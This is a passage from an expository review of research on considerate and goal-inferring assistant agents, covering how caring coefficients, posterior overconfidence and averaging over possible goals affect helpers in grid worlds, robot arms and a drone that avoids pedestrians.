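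| Loss only | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$ | Where it was, because moving it would hurt agent 6 |

In the loss-only rule, $s_0$ is the agent's starting state. The agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were in $s_0$, but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

The list of value functions can describe several people or several guesses about one person, and the formulas are the same in both cases. In the doll example, the probabilities are equal shares for a known group of visitors. In goal inference, they are the agent's posterior, which may be badly wrong.

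An agent that receives its score only at the end might put off a bad score by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if every step carries a penalty, later rewards count in full, and some policy is certain to finish. This is because the penalties for never finishing would add up without limit.

### Two agents and one key

The main test, Craft World, is a grid inspired by the game Minecraft. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the key to a factory. There is only one key, and an agent can put it down in only two places. Each step carries a penalty of 1.

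In one version, the agents take turns. With a caring coefficient of zero, the first agent makes its box and leaves with the key, so the second can't make one. With a positive coefficient, it returns the key on its way out. At high coefficients, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the second agent. This lowers the first agent's reward more than it raises the second's, so their average reward falls.

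The 2021 version also puts both agents in the world at the same time. The second agent follows a fixed routine and loses 100 if it can't finish its task. The first agent's behaviour then depends on its caring coefficient as follows:

| Caring coefficient | First agent's behaviour | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
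| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits and lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Both switching points follow from the returns. Returning the key lowers the first agent's return by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers the first agent's return by another 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only for an agent that gives the other more weight than itself.

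In this experiment, the first agent knows what the second one wants, as in nearly all the experiments in *Be Considerate*. In a few, the agent spreads its probability over several possible goals, but the true one is always among them.

### What a mistaken belief does

Alamdari and colleagues did not give the Craft World agent a mistaken belief, but their figures are enough to calculate what one would do. Suppose the first agent gives a probability $p$ to the second agent's needing the key, and assumes that otherwise the key makes no difference. The expected saving from returning it is then $90p$, and the agent returns it only if

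$$90 \times \alpha_2 \times p > 1$$

At a caring coefficient of 0.5, $p$ has to exceed 1/45, or about 2.2%.

The first agent can therefore misjudge the second agent's needs quite badly without doing harm. If the second agent needs the key six times in ten and the first puts the chance at one in ten, the first still returns the key. It does harm only if it is at least about 98% sure that the second agent doesn't need the key.

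Misleading evidence can produce that much certainty quickly. Suppose the agent in Craft World starts from even odds that the second agent needs the key and, like the workshop robot, treats each clue as four-to-one evidence, in this case that the second agent doesn't need it. After three clues, the first agent puts the probability of need at 1.5% and leaves with the key. If the second agent actually needs the key on 30% of such occasions, the first saves itself 1 each time and the second loses an average of 27.

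A higher caring coefficient helps, but not by much:

| Caring coefficient | The agent keeps the key if its probability of need is below | Surplus of misleading clues required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 3 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 5 |
| 100 | 0.011% | 7 |

Every further clue divides the probability by about four, so the coefficient has to quadruple. After eight clues, it would have to be above 728. An agent with a coefficient that high would behave absurdly whenever it did recognise a need. In another example from *Be Considerate*, a gardener loses 20 whenever somebody walks through their garden, which lies on the shortest path to an exit. The acting agent goes round the garden if its coefficient for the gardener is 1, but if the coefficient is 10, it takes a loss of 50 to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the long way.

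Further training wouldn't correct the mistake either. The extra reward comes from the agent's own list of value functions and doesn't depend on whether the second agent actually makes its box, so an agent with the wrong list gets better at serving goals the second agent doesn't have.

The agent can also misjudge the stakes. The figure of 90 reflects the researchers' choice of a 100-point penalty for failure. If the agent thought the second agent would lose only 9 points without the key, the threshold at a coefficient of 0.5 would rise from 2.2% to 22%, so a fairly modest error about the probability would be enough to cause harm. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for this.

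The 2022 kitchen experiments come closest to testing false belief. They compare the considerate agent with one that assumes the next cook will have the same abilities it has. Alamdari and colleagues adapted this second agent from an earlier method that protects an agent's ability to do its own future tasks. In one scenario, cooking with peanuts contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for most cooks, but a cook with an allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The considerate agent, which has the right model of the next cook, disinfects the kitchen. The second agent only cleans it, so the allergic cook can't make a meal.

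The rival did make an effort for the next cook, but it fell one step short because its model didn't allow for an allergy. In another scenario, the same assumption led it to put the salt on a top shelf, and a shorter cook had to take just one extra step. So the same kind of wrong model can be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on what the next person needs.

### How the three rules cope

Under the expected-value rule, the agent weighs somebody's need for the key in proportion to its posterior probability that the need exists. If that probability falls from 50% to 0.5%, the weight falls a hundredfold, whatever the true chance is.

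The same thing happens in a variant that protects abilities. Alamdari and colleagues use *options*, a reinforcement learning term for packaged skills that can each be started from a certain set of states. Five agents may each want to collect a package from a locked mail room, and the acting agent chooses where to leave the key. Four of them can enter Room 2, but only the Common Area, which is further away, is open to all five. With a probability of 20% for each agent and a caring coefficient of 25, the acting agent walks to the Common Area. If it gave the agent who can't enter Room 2 a probability below 4%, it would stop at Room 2, because the expected benefit of going on would be below 1 and the detour takes at least one step.

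The worst-case rule is much better protected against a falling posterior, since it ignores how probable each hypothesis is as long as the probability isn't zero. In Craft World, a second agent who needs the key scores −33 if the first returns it and −123 if not. Suppose that one who doesn't need it would score −25 either way. The worst case is −33 with the key returned and −123 without it. The difference is still 90 if the first agent thinks the chance that the second needs the key is one in a billion, so the first agent returns it at any coefficient above 0.011.

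But under this rule, absurd hypotheses can also determine what the agent does. For example, the agent might consider a visitor who hates seeing the key in its usual place, and who would score −200 if it were there and −20 if it were gone. The worst case is then −200 if the agent returns the key and −123 if it doesn't, so the agent takes the key, however improbable this visitor is. If the agent instead considers a visitor who would score −1,000 in every state, the worst case is −1,000 whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to return the key to anybody.

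A designer could keep such visitors out by deleting every hypothesis below some small probability. This brings the original problem back, because the deletion depends on the posterior. With a cut-off of 0.1%, five misleading clues are enough to delete "needs the key", and the worst-case rule then no longer protects it. Rounding can also delete a hypothesis unintentionally. If the workshop robot stored its probabilities directly in single precision, a common number format in machine learning, the probability of bench B would round to exactly zero by the time the surplus reached 75 steps. A surplus of eight would be enough if the robot counted each step ten times. No version of the rule can protect a goal that was missing from the list from the start.

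The loss-only rule multiplies each possible loss by the same posterior that the expected-value rule uses. In Craft World it gives the same threshold of 2.2%, provided the key started somewhere at least as convenient as where the agent would return it. So it doesn't protect a need that the agent has wrongly dismissed.

The loss-only rule does remove one motive for harm, though. Suppose the agent playing with the doll becomes falsely certain that the next visitor will come through one particular door. Under the expected-value rule, a high enough coefficient makes it carry the doll to that door, possibly a long way from the visitor who really comes. Under the loss-only rule, the agent gains nothing by improving on the doll's original position, so it has no reason to move the doll for the imaginary visitor. An agent that is wrong about what people want does less damage if it isn't trying to please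 them. But the loss-only rule also gives the agent no credit for help that would have been welcome, such as in one of the kitchen scenarios, where an agent under the expected-value rule turns the oven on for the next cook and saves them two steps.

### Where the probabilities could come from

All three rules start from a list of value functions, and two also depend on the probability of each function. Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how an agent would acquire a realistic distribution. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* assumes the distribution could come from watching the environment, from simulation or from crowdsourcing. Their workshop paper *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* warns that an agent with an inappropriate distribution might cause more side effects "in a misguided effort to help others". Their 2024 paper *Being Considerate as a Pathway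 Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* presents the framework as a way to respect people's differing values, but again takes the distribution as given.

A later paper, *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022), used *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer what another agent wants, working backwards from its actions to the rewards that would explain them. A follow-up, *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023), retested this method and found that it sometimes inferred the wrong rewards. In one game, the learning agent could open a door to let another agent reach a pellet. The method wrongly inferred that the other agent disliked having the door open, and the learner opened it less often than it might have. In a second game, the method failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed, and the learner harmed it about as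 often as a selfish agent did.

Senadeera and colleagues attribute the second failure to scale, since the inferred rewards for taking a step and pressing a button were far larger than the others. But only the learner could open the door, so the other agent could not show by its own choices that it wanted the door open. More generally, people's behaviour may be least informative about what they want but can't do for themselves, which is often where a considerate agent could help.

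EMOTE's own method trains a neural network to change the other agent's situation into one where the learner would act the same way. If the other agent heads for red pellets and the learner likes green ones, the network learns to recolour the scene, and the learner then values the recoloured scene as its own. This produced more consistent rewards and less harm than the earlier method, although it works only where the two agents care about comparable things. Both methods give the learner a single estimate of the other agent's rewards, with no probabilities attached. In effect, the learner commits to one hypothesis about the other agent's goal and has no second hypothesis to limit its actions if the first is wrong.

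A simpler approach is to assume that others want what the agent wants. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, did this by having the learner imagine itself in the other's place. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent learn a model of its own rewards and apply it to what it sees happening to the others. In one of their test games, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, which earns no reward. Their agents learned to cooperate without access to one another's rewards, and agents in the best version shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

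Mohamed and colleagues then violated the assumption by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Agents using their method still divided the returns more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards, and the poorest agent was better off. This is a mild test, since every agent still wanted apples. They acknowledge that an agent's model of its own reward can't represent another agent whose rewards come from entirely different events, and they leave open whether the assumption misleads agents that would otherwise respond to differences in value.

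In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that judges how its actions affect somebody else without guessing at that person's specific goals. It makes up a set of random reward functions, learns from its own experience how valuable each state would be under each of them, and averages the results. They contrast this with the method of Alamdari and colleagues, which they say needs the rewards of others. They tested their agent in a small grid based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child trapped inside. In a version where the rescue required a detour, the agent saved the trapped person in 99.8% of late training episodes, but never did so without the term for the other person's interests.

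The random rewards stay the same whatever the other person does, so averaging over them can't lead to false certainty about a goal, but it also can't reveal that somebody has an unusual need. The agent also judges the other person's situation by its own experience. That works for the vat, because the agent can get trapped in one too. It would probably fail with the peanuts, because an agent without an allergy has no experience of what contamination does to a cook who has one.

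An agent may also have to work out which parts of its surroundings are other agents before it can work out what they want. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) made an early attempt at this in *Artificial Empathy*, using a 15-by-15 grid. Their system observed a trained agent heading for an edge of the grid and a decoy moving at random. It wasn't told which was which, or what actions the trained agent was taking. By imitating the trained agent, it learned to perform nearly as well. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a demonstration of feasibility, with one decoy and a full view of the grid. Their training also penalises the system for spreading its probability over several possible actions, to make it commit to a prediction. That helps with imitation, but it would be a poor way to get probabilities that a considerate agent could rely on.

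*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) comes closest to supplying the missing distribution because it computes a Bayesian posterior over what other agents want. It calculates the likelihoods with the Boltzmann model, so its posterior can become overconfident, as the workshop robot's did. The paper also tries to separate what agents want for themselves from how much they value others' welfare, because the same behaviour can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate. Somebody who fetches the factory key every morning may want to make a box, or may be unlocking the door for a friend. An agent that mistakes the second motive for the first could return the key to a person who has no use for it while the friend waits outside.

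## A helper that commits to one goal, and one that weighs them all

Several of the learners just described kept a single guess about what another agent wanted and acted on it. In *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) measured what a helper gains by keeping all its guesses and weighing them.

The experiment puts two programs in a grid of rooms with coloured doors. The *actor* has to reach a goal in one of the rooms, and needs the matching key for each locked door on its way. The *helper* can also fetch keys and open doors, and it can walk through walls, but it isn't told which of two to six possible goals the actor has. Unlike a language-model assistant, it can't ask. The actor always follows the shortest plan, and replans when it detects a change. It gives the helper no instructions, but it is closer to a user than to a bystander because the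 helper's only purpose is to save it steps.

### From footsteps to goals

The workshop robot reasoned directly from steps to benches, but this helper first works out which *subtask* the actor is probably doing, and then which goals that subtask would serve. A subtask is a single change to the world, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door.

For each subtask $c$, the helper calculates $\Delta d_c$, the number of extra steps the actor has taken compared with the best route to that subtask. As in the Boltzmann model, the likelihood falls exponentially with the extra cost:

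$$L(s \mid c) = \frac{\exp(-\Delta d_c)}{\sum_k \exp(-\Delta d_k)}$$

If the actor has walked straight towards the blue key, and this has cost it two steps on the way to the red key, the evidence favours the blue key by about 7.4 to 1. The helper then counts how many subtasks each goal would still require after the current one, and marks down the goals for which the current subtask would be wasted effort. Combining the two layers gives the posterior for each goal:

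$$P(g \mid s) = \sum_c P(g \mid c)\, P(c \mid s)$$

When somebody picks up a key or opens a door, the helper uses its latest posterior as the new prior and starts on a new set of subtasks.

This design limits how much the helper can conclude from walking alone. The posterior for a goal is a weighted average of the values $P(g \mid c)$, which stay the same until the next subtask is finished, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Suppose an actor that wants the goal behind the blue door is seven times as likely to fetch the blue key as one that wants the goal behind the red door. Starting from even odds, the helper's belief in the first goal can't pass 7/8 while the actor is walking to the key, however many steps that takes. The workshop robot's odds had no such ceiling. (The ceiling moves with each completed subtask, so a long series of them can still produce near-certainty.)

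### Choosing help by its average payoff

The helper next considers each subtask it could do itself. For each goal $g$, it calculates $\Delta C_g(c)$, the number of steps the actor would save if subtask $c$ were already done. It then averages these savings over the posterior and starts on the subtask with the highest result:

$$\text{Expected payoff}(c) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\Delta C_g(c)$$

The 2024 assistant from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chooses its actions on the same principle. Picking up a key saves the actor nothing by itself, so the assistant values that action by how much opening the door with the key will save the actor.

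In one of the paper's examples, an actor heading for the goal behind the blue door needs 17 steps alone and 11 if the helper opens the door first, a saving of 6. Suppose opening the red door would save 8 steps for an actor heading for the other goal, and each door helps with only one goal. When the helper considers the two goals equally likely, opening the red door saves an expected 4 steps and opening the blue door 3, so the helper sets out for the red key. After the actor takes a few steps, the helper's belief in the blue-door goal rises to about 80%. The expected saving is now 1.6 steps for the red door and 4.8 for the blue, so the helper turns round.

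The rule accounts only for the next useful change and ignores the helper's own walking. It also never counts a loss to the actor. If a subtask wouldn't save the actor any steps for some goal, the method searches for a later subtask that would and uses that saving instead, or drops the subtask if there is none. A helper that takes a key the actor was about to fetch therefore doesn't count the delay against itself. This omission could matter because the simulation allows the helper to get in the actor's way. A considerate agent would have to weigh such losses as well as the benefits.

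### Two helpers that never change their minds

Shen and colleagues compared this averaging helper with four others. Two of them commit to a single goal. One picks the most likely goal after observing six actions, and the other commits as soon as any goal's probability is 0.05 above an equal share. Both treat all the goals as equally likely until they commit, and neither revises its choice. The third helper uses the payoff rule with equal probabilities throughout, so it infers nothing about the actor. The fourth and simplest takes the nearest key to the nearest door.

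The 0.05 threshold is very low. With two goals, the helper commits when it gives one of them a 55% probability. With six, it commits at about 22%, when its choice is, by its own estimate, 78% likely to be wrong. The helper therefore commits with hardly any overconfidence. A higher threshold might have made it more competitive with the helper that weighs all the goals, but the paper reports only this setting.

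The design called for 100 layouts for each number of goals, 500 in all. The average number of steps saved was as follows:

| Helper | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 14.42 | 9.89 | 17.01 | 15.88 | 11.57 | 13.71 |
| Threshold | 14.53 | 8.73 | 13.84 | 12.75 | 10.53 | 12.03 |
| Equal probabilities | 13.29 | 6.34 | 12.06 | 11.06 | 8.20 | 10.14 |
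| Six actions | 11.44 | 6.84 | 13.78 | 9.81 | 8.08 | 9.93 |
| Nearest key | 1.86 | 2.22 | 5.21 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 4.13 |

The actor needed 54.55 steps on average without help, so the averaging helper saved about a quarter of them. Most of that saving required no goal inference, since the helper that gave every goal equal probability saved 10.14 steps by doing things that were useful on average.

Committing after six actions was slightly worse on average than never guessing. The paper says that helpers with goal recognition consistently did better than those without, but its table shows otherwise for two, five and six goals. The six-action helper saved the actor steps in more instances than the equal-probability helper (58% against 45%), but its average was lower, so it must have saved fewer steps when it helped or added more steps when it didn't.

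We can't tell which from the paper's figures, because they don't separate out the harm from wrong help. An instance counts as a success if the actor saved any steps, and the rest include both help that made no difference and help that slowed the actor down. The averaging helper succeeded 65% of the time. The published averages are consistent with its successes saving an average of 21 steps if it never slowed the actor, or 27 if it added 10 steps in each of the remaining instances. The worst outcome here is a longer walk, because each run continues until the actor arrives.

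(One row of the results table is a misprint. It is labelled as the number of steps without help, but it repeats the success rates of the nearest-key helper. Those rates themselves look genuine: the overall figure of 40.04% is 203 out of 507, and all the other success rates also fit 507 instances, slightly more than the stated 500.)

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the committing helpers ignore both the less likely goals and all later evidence. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, come closer to separating these. In their simulated apartments, a helper assists with chores such as laying the table. One version plans for whichever goal currently seems most likely and can switch at any step. Their own version keeps 20 guesses and favours help that many of them call for. It finished the chores faster, and its lead was larger when the network proposing the goals had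 less training data and was therefore less accurate. (It also checked its guesses against the person's actions, which the rival didn't do, so weighing several goals may not explain the whole lead.)

In one example, the person takes out two forks. The helper infers that the person also needs two plates but can't tell whether they will eat at the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands over the plates instead of choosing a table. It also puts back objects that turn out not to be needed. When it couldn't do this, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

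### Walking past the wrong goal

Shen and colleagues illustrate the danger of committing early with an actor that has to pass one goal to reach another. The near goal is behind a red door, and the far goal is behind that door and then a green one. An actor heading for the far goal fetches the red key, opens the red door, fetches the green key and opens the green door. On the way it passes close to the near goal, so the threshold helper gives that goal the higher probability and commits to it. The helper would have helped most by opening a blue door in advance, which gives the actor another way to the far goal, but a helper committed to the near goal has no reason to open it.

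The colleague in the workshop also walked past the wrong bench, and the robot's belief there became wrong by a factor of a thousand. Here a much smaller error is enough to make the helper commit too early. Both plans begin with the same key and door, so the early evidence should be close to even, but with two goals the helper commits at 55%. Once the actor has walked past the near goal, its behaviour points clearly to the far one, but only the averaging helper can use that evidence, because the threshold helper has already committed.

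Shen and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as the number of goals grows, because there are more wrong goals to walk past. The results only partly support this. The averaging helper's lead over the threshold helper grew from zero steps with two goals to about three with four or five, then fell to one with six.

### When an early guess is cheap

Early commitment did well when there were two possible goals. The threshold helper saved the actor some steps in 77% of instances, against 70% for the averaging helper, and its average saving was slightly higher. The seven-point difference could easily be chance, but committing early clearly did no harm here. With only two goals, the one that seems slightly more likely is usually the right one, and a helper that acts on it gets a head start.

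Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, identify conditions under which guessing does little harm, however many goals the person might have. In their model, the helper offers something before each of the person's actions, such as an open door or a shortcut to a folder. The person accepts the offer if it suits their goal, and otherwise carries on as if nothing had happened. The helper drops goals that the person's actions have ruled out, keeps the prior relative weights of the rest, and makes the offer that suits the goals with the largest total weight.

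Each rejected offer then removes at least half of the remaining probability weight. If the offer suited goals holding at least half the weight, the rejection rules them all out. If it suited less, whatever the person did instead suits no more weight than the offer did, and only the goals compatible with that action remain. A person whose goal had prior probability $p$ will therefore reject at most $\log_2(1/p)$ offers. With six equally likely goals, the limit is two rejections. If the helper wrongly gives the true goal a starting probability of one in a million, the limit is still only 19.

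So when a wrong guess is harmless and the helper keeps learning from its mistakes, even severe overconfidence does little damage. In the workshop, though, the colleague would have lost her bench at the first mistaken "offer". The proof also requires that the person never do anything that is unsuitable for their goal under the model, because the helper would then permanently rule out the true goal.

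### An actor that sometimes acts at random

In the main experiment, the helper's model of the actor was exactly right. Shen and colleagues also tested an actor that takes a random action with some probability at each step. The table gives the average number of steps the actor needed, so lower numbers are better.

| Chance of a random action | No help | Averaging | Equal probabilities | Threshold | Six actions |
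|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 54.55 | 40.84 | 44.41 | 42.52 | 44.62 |
| 0.1 | 63.59 | 47.29 | 49.65 | 51.34 | 53.23 |
| 0.2 | 75.25 | 50.55 | 51.75 | 59.62 | 59.62 |
| 0.3 | 90.58 | 57.69 | 60.09 | 69.32 | 70.12 |
| 0.4 | 112.52 | 65.35 | 69.11 | 64.11 | 84.29 |
| 0.5 | 143.84 | 76.18 | 78.26 | 87.07 | 93.06 |

At a noise level of 0.4, the actor needed fewer steps with the threshold helper (64.11) than with the averaging helper (65.35), although according to the paper's text the averaging helper was best at every noise level. The 64.11 may be a fluke or a typing error, because the threshold helper did considerably worse at both 0.3 and 0.5.

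At all other levels with noise, both committing helpers did worse than the helper that never guessed. This is probably due in part to a threshold just above an equal share, which lets a random step or two trigger a permanent commitment. The averaging helper recovers from such steps, but it beat the equal-probability helper by less than four steps at every level, so most of its advantage over no help again came from choosing actions that suit several goals.

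Random steps are also a mild kind of error because, unlike the crate in the workshop, they don't consistently point to one wrong goal. Shen and colleagues didn't test an actor whose behaviour is misleading in that consistent way.

### A robot arm that starts before it knows

Helpers that average over goals are older than this experiment. Many earlier systems for shared control of a robot first predicted the person's goal and then helped with that goal only. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built an arm that assists for all the possible goals from the start. A person steers it with joysticks, and the arm adds movements of its own, chosen to make this average cost low:

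$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the posterior probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g(x,a,u)$ is the cost of completing that goal if the arm makes movement $a$ from position $x$ while the person's input is $u$. If all the objects are in front of the arm, moving forward helps with all of them. If the arm is midway between two objects, no movement helps with both, so the arm waits for the person to favour one.

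The method is called *hindsight optimization* because it evaluates each action as if the true goal will be known a moment later. This makes the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second, but it also means the arm never acts to find out what the person wants.

Javdani and colleagues designed their arm to update its beliefs about the person's goal only from the joystick inputs. The arm's own movements take it closer to the goals it already rates as likely. If it treated its whole path as the person's behaviour, it would count its own help as further evidence for those goals and grow steadily more confident.

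In their first study, ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The averaging arm was significantly faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021) than a system that predicted one goal and then blended its help with the person's input. People still leaned towards the predicting system, with a mean rating of 2.90 on a scale from 1 (prefer the predicting system) to 7 (prefer the averaging arm), though this wasn't statistically significant. They also felt less in control with the averaging arm. One participant acknowledged being faster with it but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

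*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested a harder task, in which 23 people speared a chosen bite of food with a fork held by the arm. The predicting system's confidence was too low for it to help 69% of the time, and on average it gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds. The averaging arm finished the task in 18.5 seconds. Much of the difficulty was in turning the fork to point downwards, which every bite required, so the arm could do this without predicting which bite the person wanted. This time people ranked the averaging arm significantly above the predicting system, but not significantly above steering with no help at all.

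The predicting system waited for so much confidence that its help came after the hard part. Shen and colleagues' threshold helper has the opposite fault, committing to a goal with very little confidence. A helper that averages over the possible goals doesn't need a threshold.

A fully automatic version of the arm was fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Sometimes the averaging arm's camera slightly misjudged the position of a bite, and the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

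In a third study, with 28 recruits, a robot stamped four gift boxes while a person tied ribbons round them. The robot had to avoid the box the person was working on, not help with it. One version chose a box once it was 50% confident about the person's choice, and then stopped watching. It collided with the person in 8 of 26 trials. A robot that stamped the boxes in a fixed order collided in 12, and the averaging robot in none. The averaging robot was the slowest, at 65.9 seconds per trial against 60.6 for the committing one, partly because it used less efficient motion planning. People's ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, not on which version they had worked with.

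Later studies haven't settled how much help people want. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a study of steering a moving robot, only one participant preferred the baseline HO+APF, apparently hindsight optimization combined with obstacle avoidance, and people called its help "too aggressive". The favourite, with 19 votes, gave little help until the robot was close to a likely goal or an obstacle. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* similarly concludes that assistance should decrease as uncertainty about the goal grows. Its system still uses the whole distribution of goals, and when the goal was very uncertain, it completed tasks 23% faster than methods that predict first and help afterwards. The fork study suggests an exception, because early help was valuable when every goal required the same first move.

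People also notice when a robot pursues the wrong goal. In the study by Fu and colleagues, 11 of 12 participants preferred the new system, and some complained that one of the other systems "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

### When averaging becomes commitment

Averaging doesn't always prevent that. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched automatically for situations in which the hindsight-optimization arm fails. Some failures were unsurprising, such as when the simulated user steered very erratically near two bottles standing close together. But the arm also failed when the user steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood just in front of the one the user wanted. The arm reached the front bottle and stopped there.

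Part of the cause was the cost function, which falls as the arm nears an object. As the arm passed the first bottle, this drop moved nearly all the probability to that bottle. The average then pointed at the first bottle too, and the arm's own movement cancelled the user's input. A real user could have reached the second bottle, but only by pushing the joystick fully to overcome the arm's movement. Removing the drop in cost fixed the problem. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also suggest penalising actions that lead to very high confidence in one goal, or allowing for the possibility that the user changes goals.

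This is the same layout as in Shen and colleagues' example, with a near goal on the way to a far one. Averaging over goals was the remedy in their example, but it failed here because the posterior put almost all its probability on one goal.

A short calculation shows how quickly this happens. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability of every goal except the favourite, and let $R$ be the most steps that any help could save for one of those other goals. Suppose one kind of help saves $m$ more steps for the favourite goal than another kind does. The averaging helper is certain to choose it, as a committed helper would, if

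$$m > \frac{\varepsilon R}{1-\varepsilon}$$

In the key-and-door world, take $R$ to be 55 steps, about the length of an average journey without help.

| Probability of the favourite goal | Advantage that always decides the choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 55 steps |
| 80% | more than 14 steps |
| 95% | more than 2.9 steps |
| 99% | more than 0.6 steps |
| 99.9% | more than 0.06 steps |

At 80% confidence, the other goals can still change what the helper does. But savings come in whole steps, so above about 98% the averaging helper makes the same choice as a committed one unless two kinds of help are exactly tied for the favourite goal. In a tie, it chooses the one more useful for the other goals, which is a small benefit. It can also change course if its confidence later falls, provided it hasn't already done something irreversible for the favourite goal.

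Higher stakes increase $R$, which delays the point at which the two helpers agree. But averaging, unlike worst-case scoring, still depends on the posterior probabilities. The workshop robot was already averaging over goals when the stakes were very high, and a few misleading steps still led it to take the bench apart.

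## Robots that notice when no known goal fits

The workshop robot compared its two hypotheses only with each other, so it favored the less wrong one and could not tell from the posterior that both were bad.

A robot can detect a bad fit by inferring the rationality coefficient $\beta$ instead of fixing it in advance. When none of the listed goals explains what a person is doing, the behaviour looks random with respect to all of them, and a low $\beta$ fits best. This low value is a sign that something is wrong with the model, since the person may be perfectly rational.

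### A drone and a pedestrian

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, using a small four-rotor drone that has to cross a room where somebody is walking. The drone plans as if she won't make way for it. It has a list of places she might be heading for, but she may want to go somewhere else, or may just be pacing on the phone. In a later paper on the same method, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues describe the danger as a path that appears safe because the model gave too little probability to how she actually moves.

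The drone keeps a probability for every combination of a goal $g$ and a value of $\beta$. When she makes a movement $u$ from position $x$, it updates them all together:

$$b'(\beta, g) \propto P(u \mid x;\, \beta, g)\; b(\beta, g)$$

The likelihood is the usual exponential one. About ten logarithmically spaced values of $\beta$ are enough, which keeps the calculation fast. After each observation, the drone also moves the probabilities of the $\beta$ values slightly back towards equality, so that older evidence counts for less.

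To predict where she will be in a few seconds, the drone runs the model forward for each combination and averages the results. If $\beta$ is high, nearly all the probability follows the direct line to a goal. If $\beta$ is close to zero, she is about equally likely to go in any direction at every step, so the predicted positions spread out around her. The drone rejects any path with an estimated collision risk above 1%, and a wider spread usually forces it to leave her more room. (The estimate uses only the riskiest moment on the path, which understates the total risk. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to make up for this.)

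The same method would have saved bench B. Suppose the workshop robot had considered two values of $\beta$, its original one, with 80% of steps going towards the goal, and zero, with steps splitting evenly whatever the goal. Suppose it also gave equal priors to the four combinations of goal and $\beta$. After 25 steps, 15 of them towards A, the walk is about eight times as likely under a $\beta$ of zero as under "she wants A" with the original $\beta$. But a $\beta$ of zero makes the same predictions for both goals, so it favours neither. The odds for A come to 1.12 to 1, compared with 1,024 to 1 for the original robot. The robot still doesn't know that she wants B, but it no longer trusts the reasoning that ruled B out, and that is enough to keep it away from the bench.

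### Closer, further, faster

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the drone that inferred $\beta$ with two that kept it fixed: one at 10, which always relied on its model, and one at 0.05, which never did. They measured how close each drone came to the walker and how long it took to reach its destination, but did not report collision counts.

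| What the walker did | Closest distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Went round a coffee spill the drone didn't know about | Greatest with inferred $\beta$ | Shortest with inferred $\beta$ |
| Visited two known goals, then an unlisted one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred $\beta$ |

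So when the destination was missing from the list, inferring $\beta$ made the drone faster but didn't keep it further away. The paper's conclusion says the method produced safer paths in both difficult settings, but the distances support this only for the spill. The two fixed values were also opposite extremes, and a well-chosen value in between might have been harder to beat.

Oddly, in the spill setting, the drone that always treated its model as unreliable came closer to people than the one that inferred $\beta$, even though it made the widest predictions. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this, but it might be because the risk limit was fixed, so a prediction could be vague enough to make every path look safe. The room was 3.66 metres square, and the drone had to stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the walker. If she is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of finding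 her in any particular square of that size is 0.7%, which is below the 1% limit. However, the drone enlarges the square to allow for its own flying errors, which could push the figure back over the limit.

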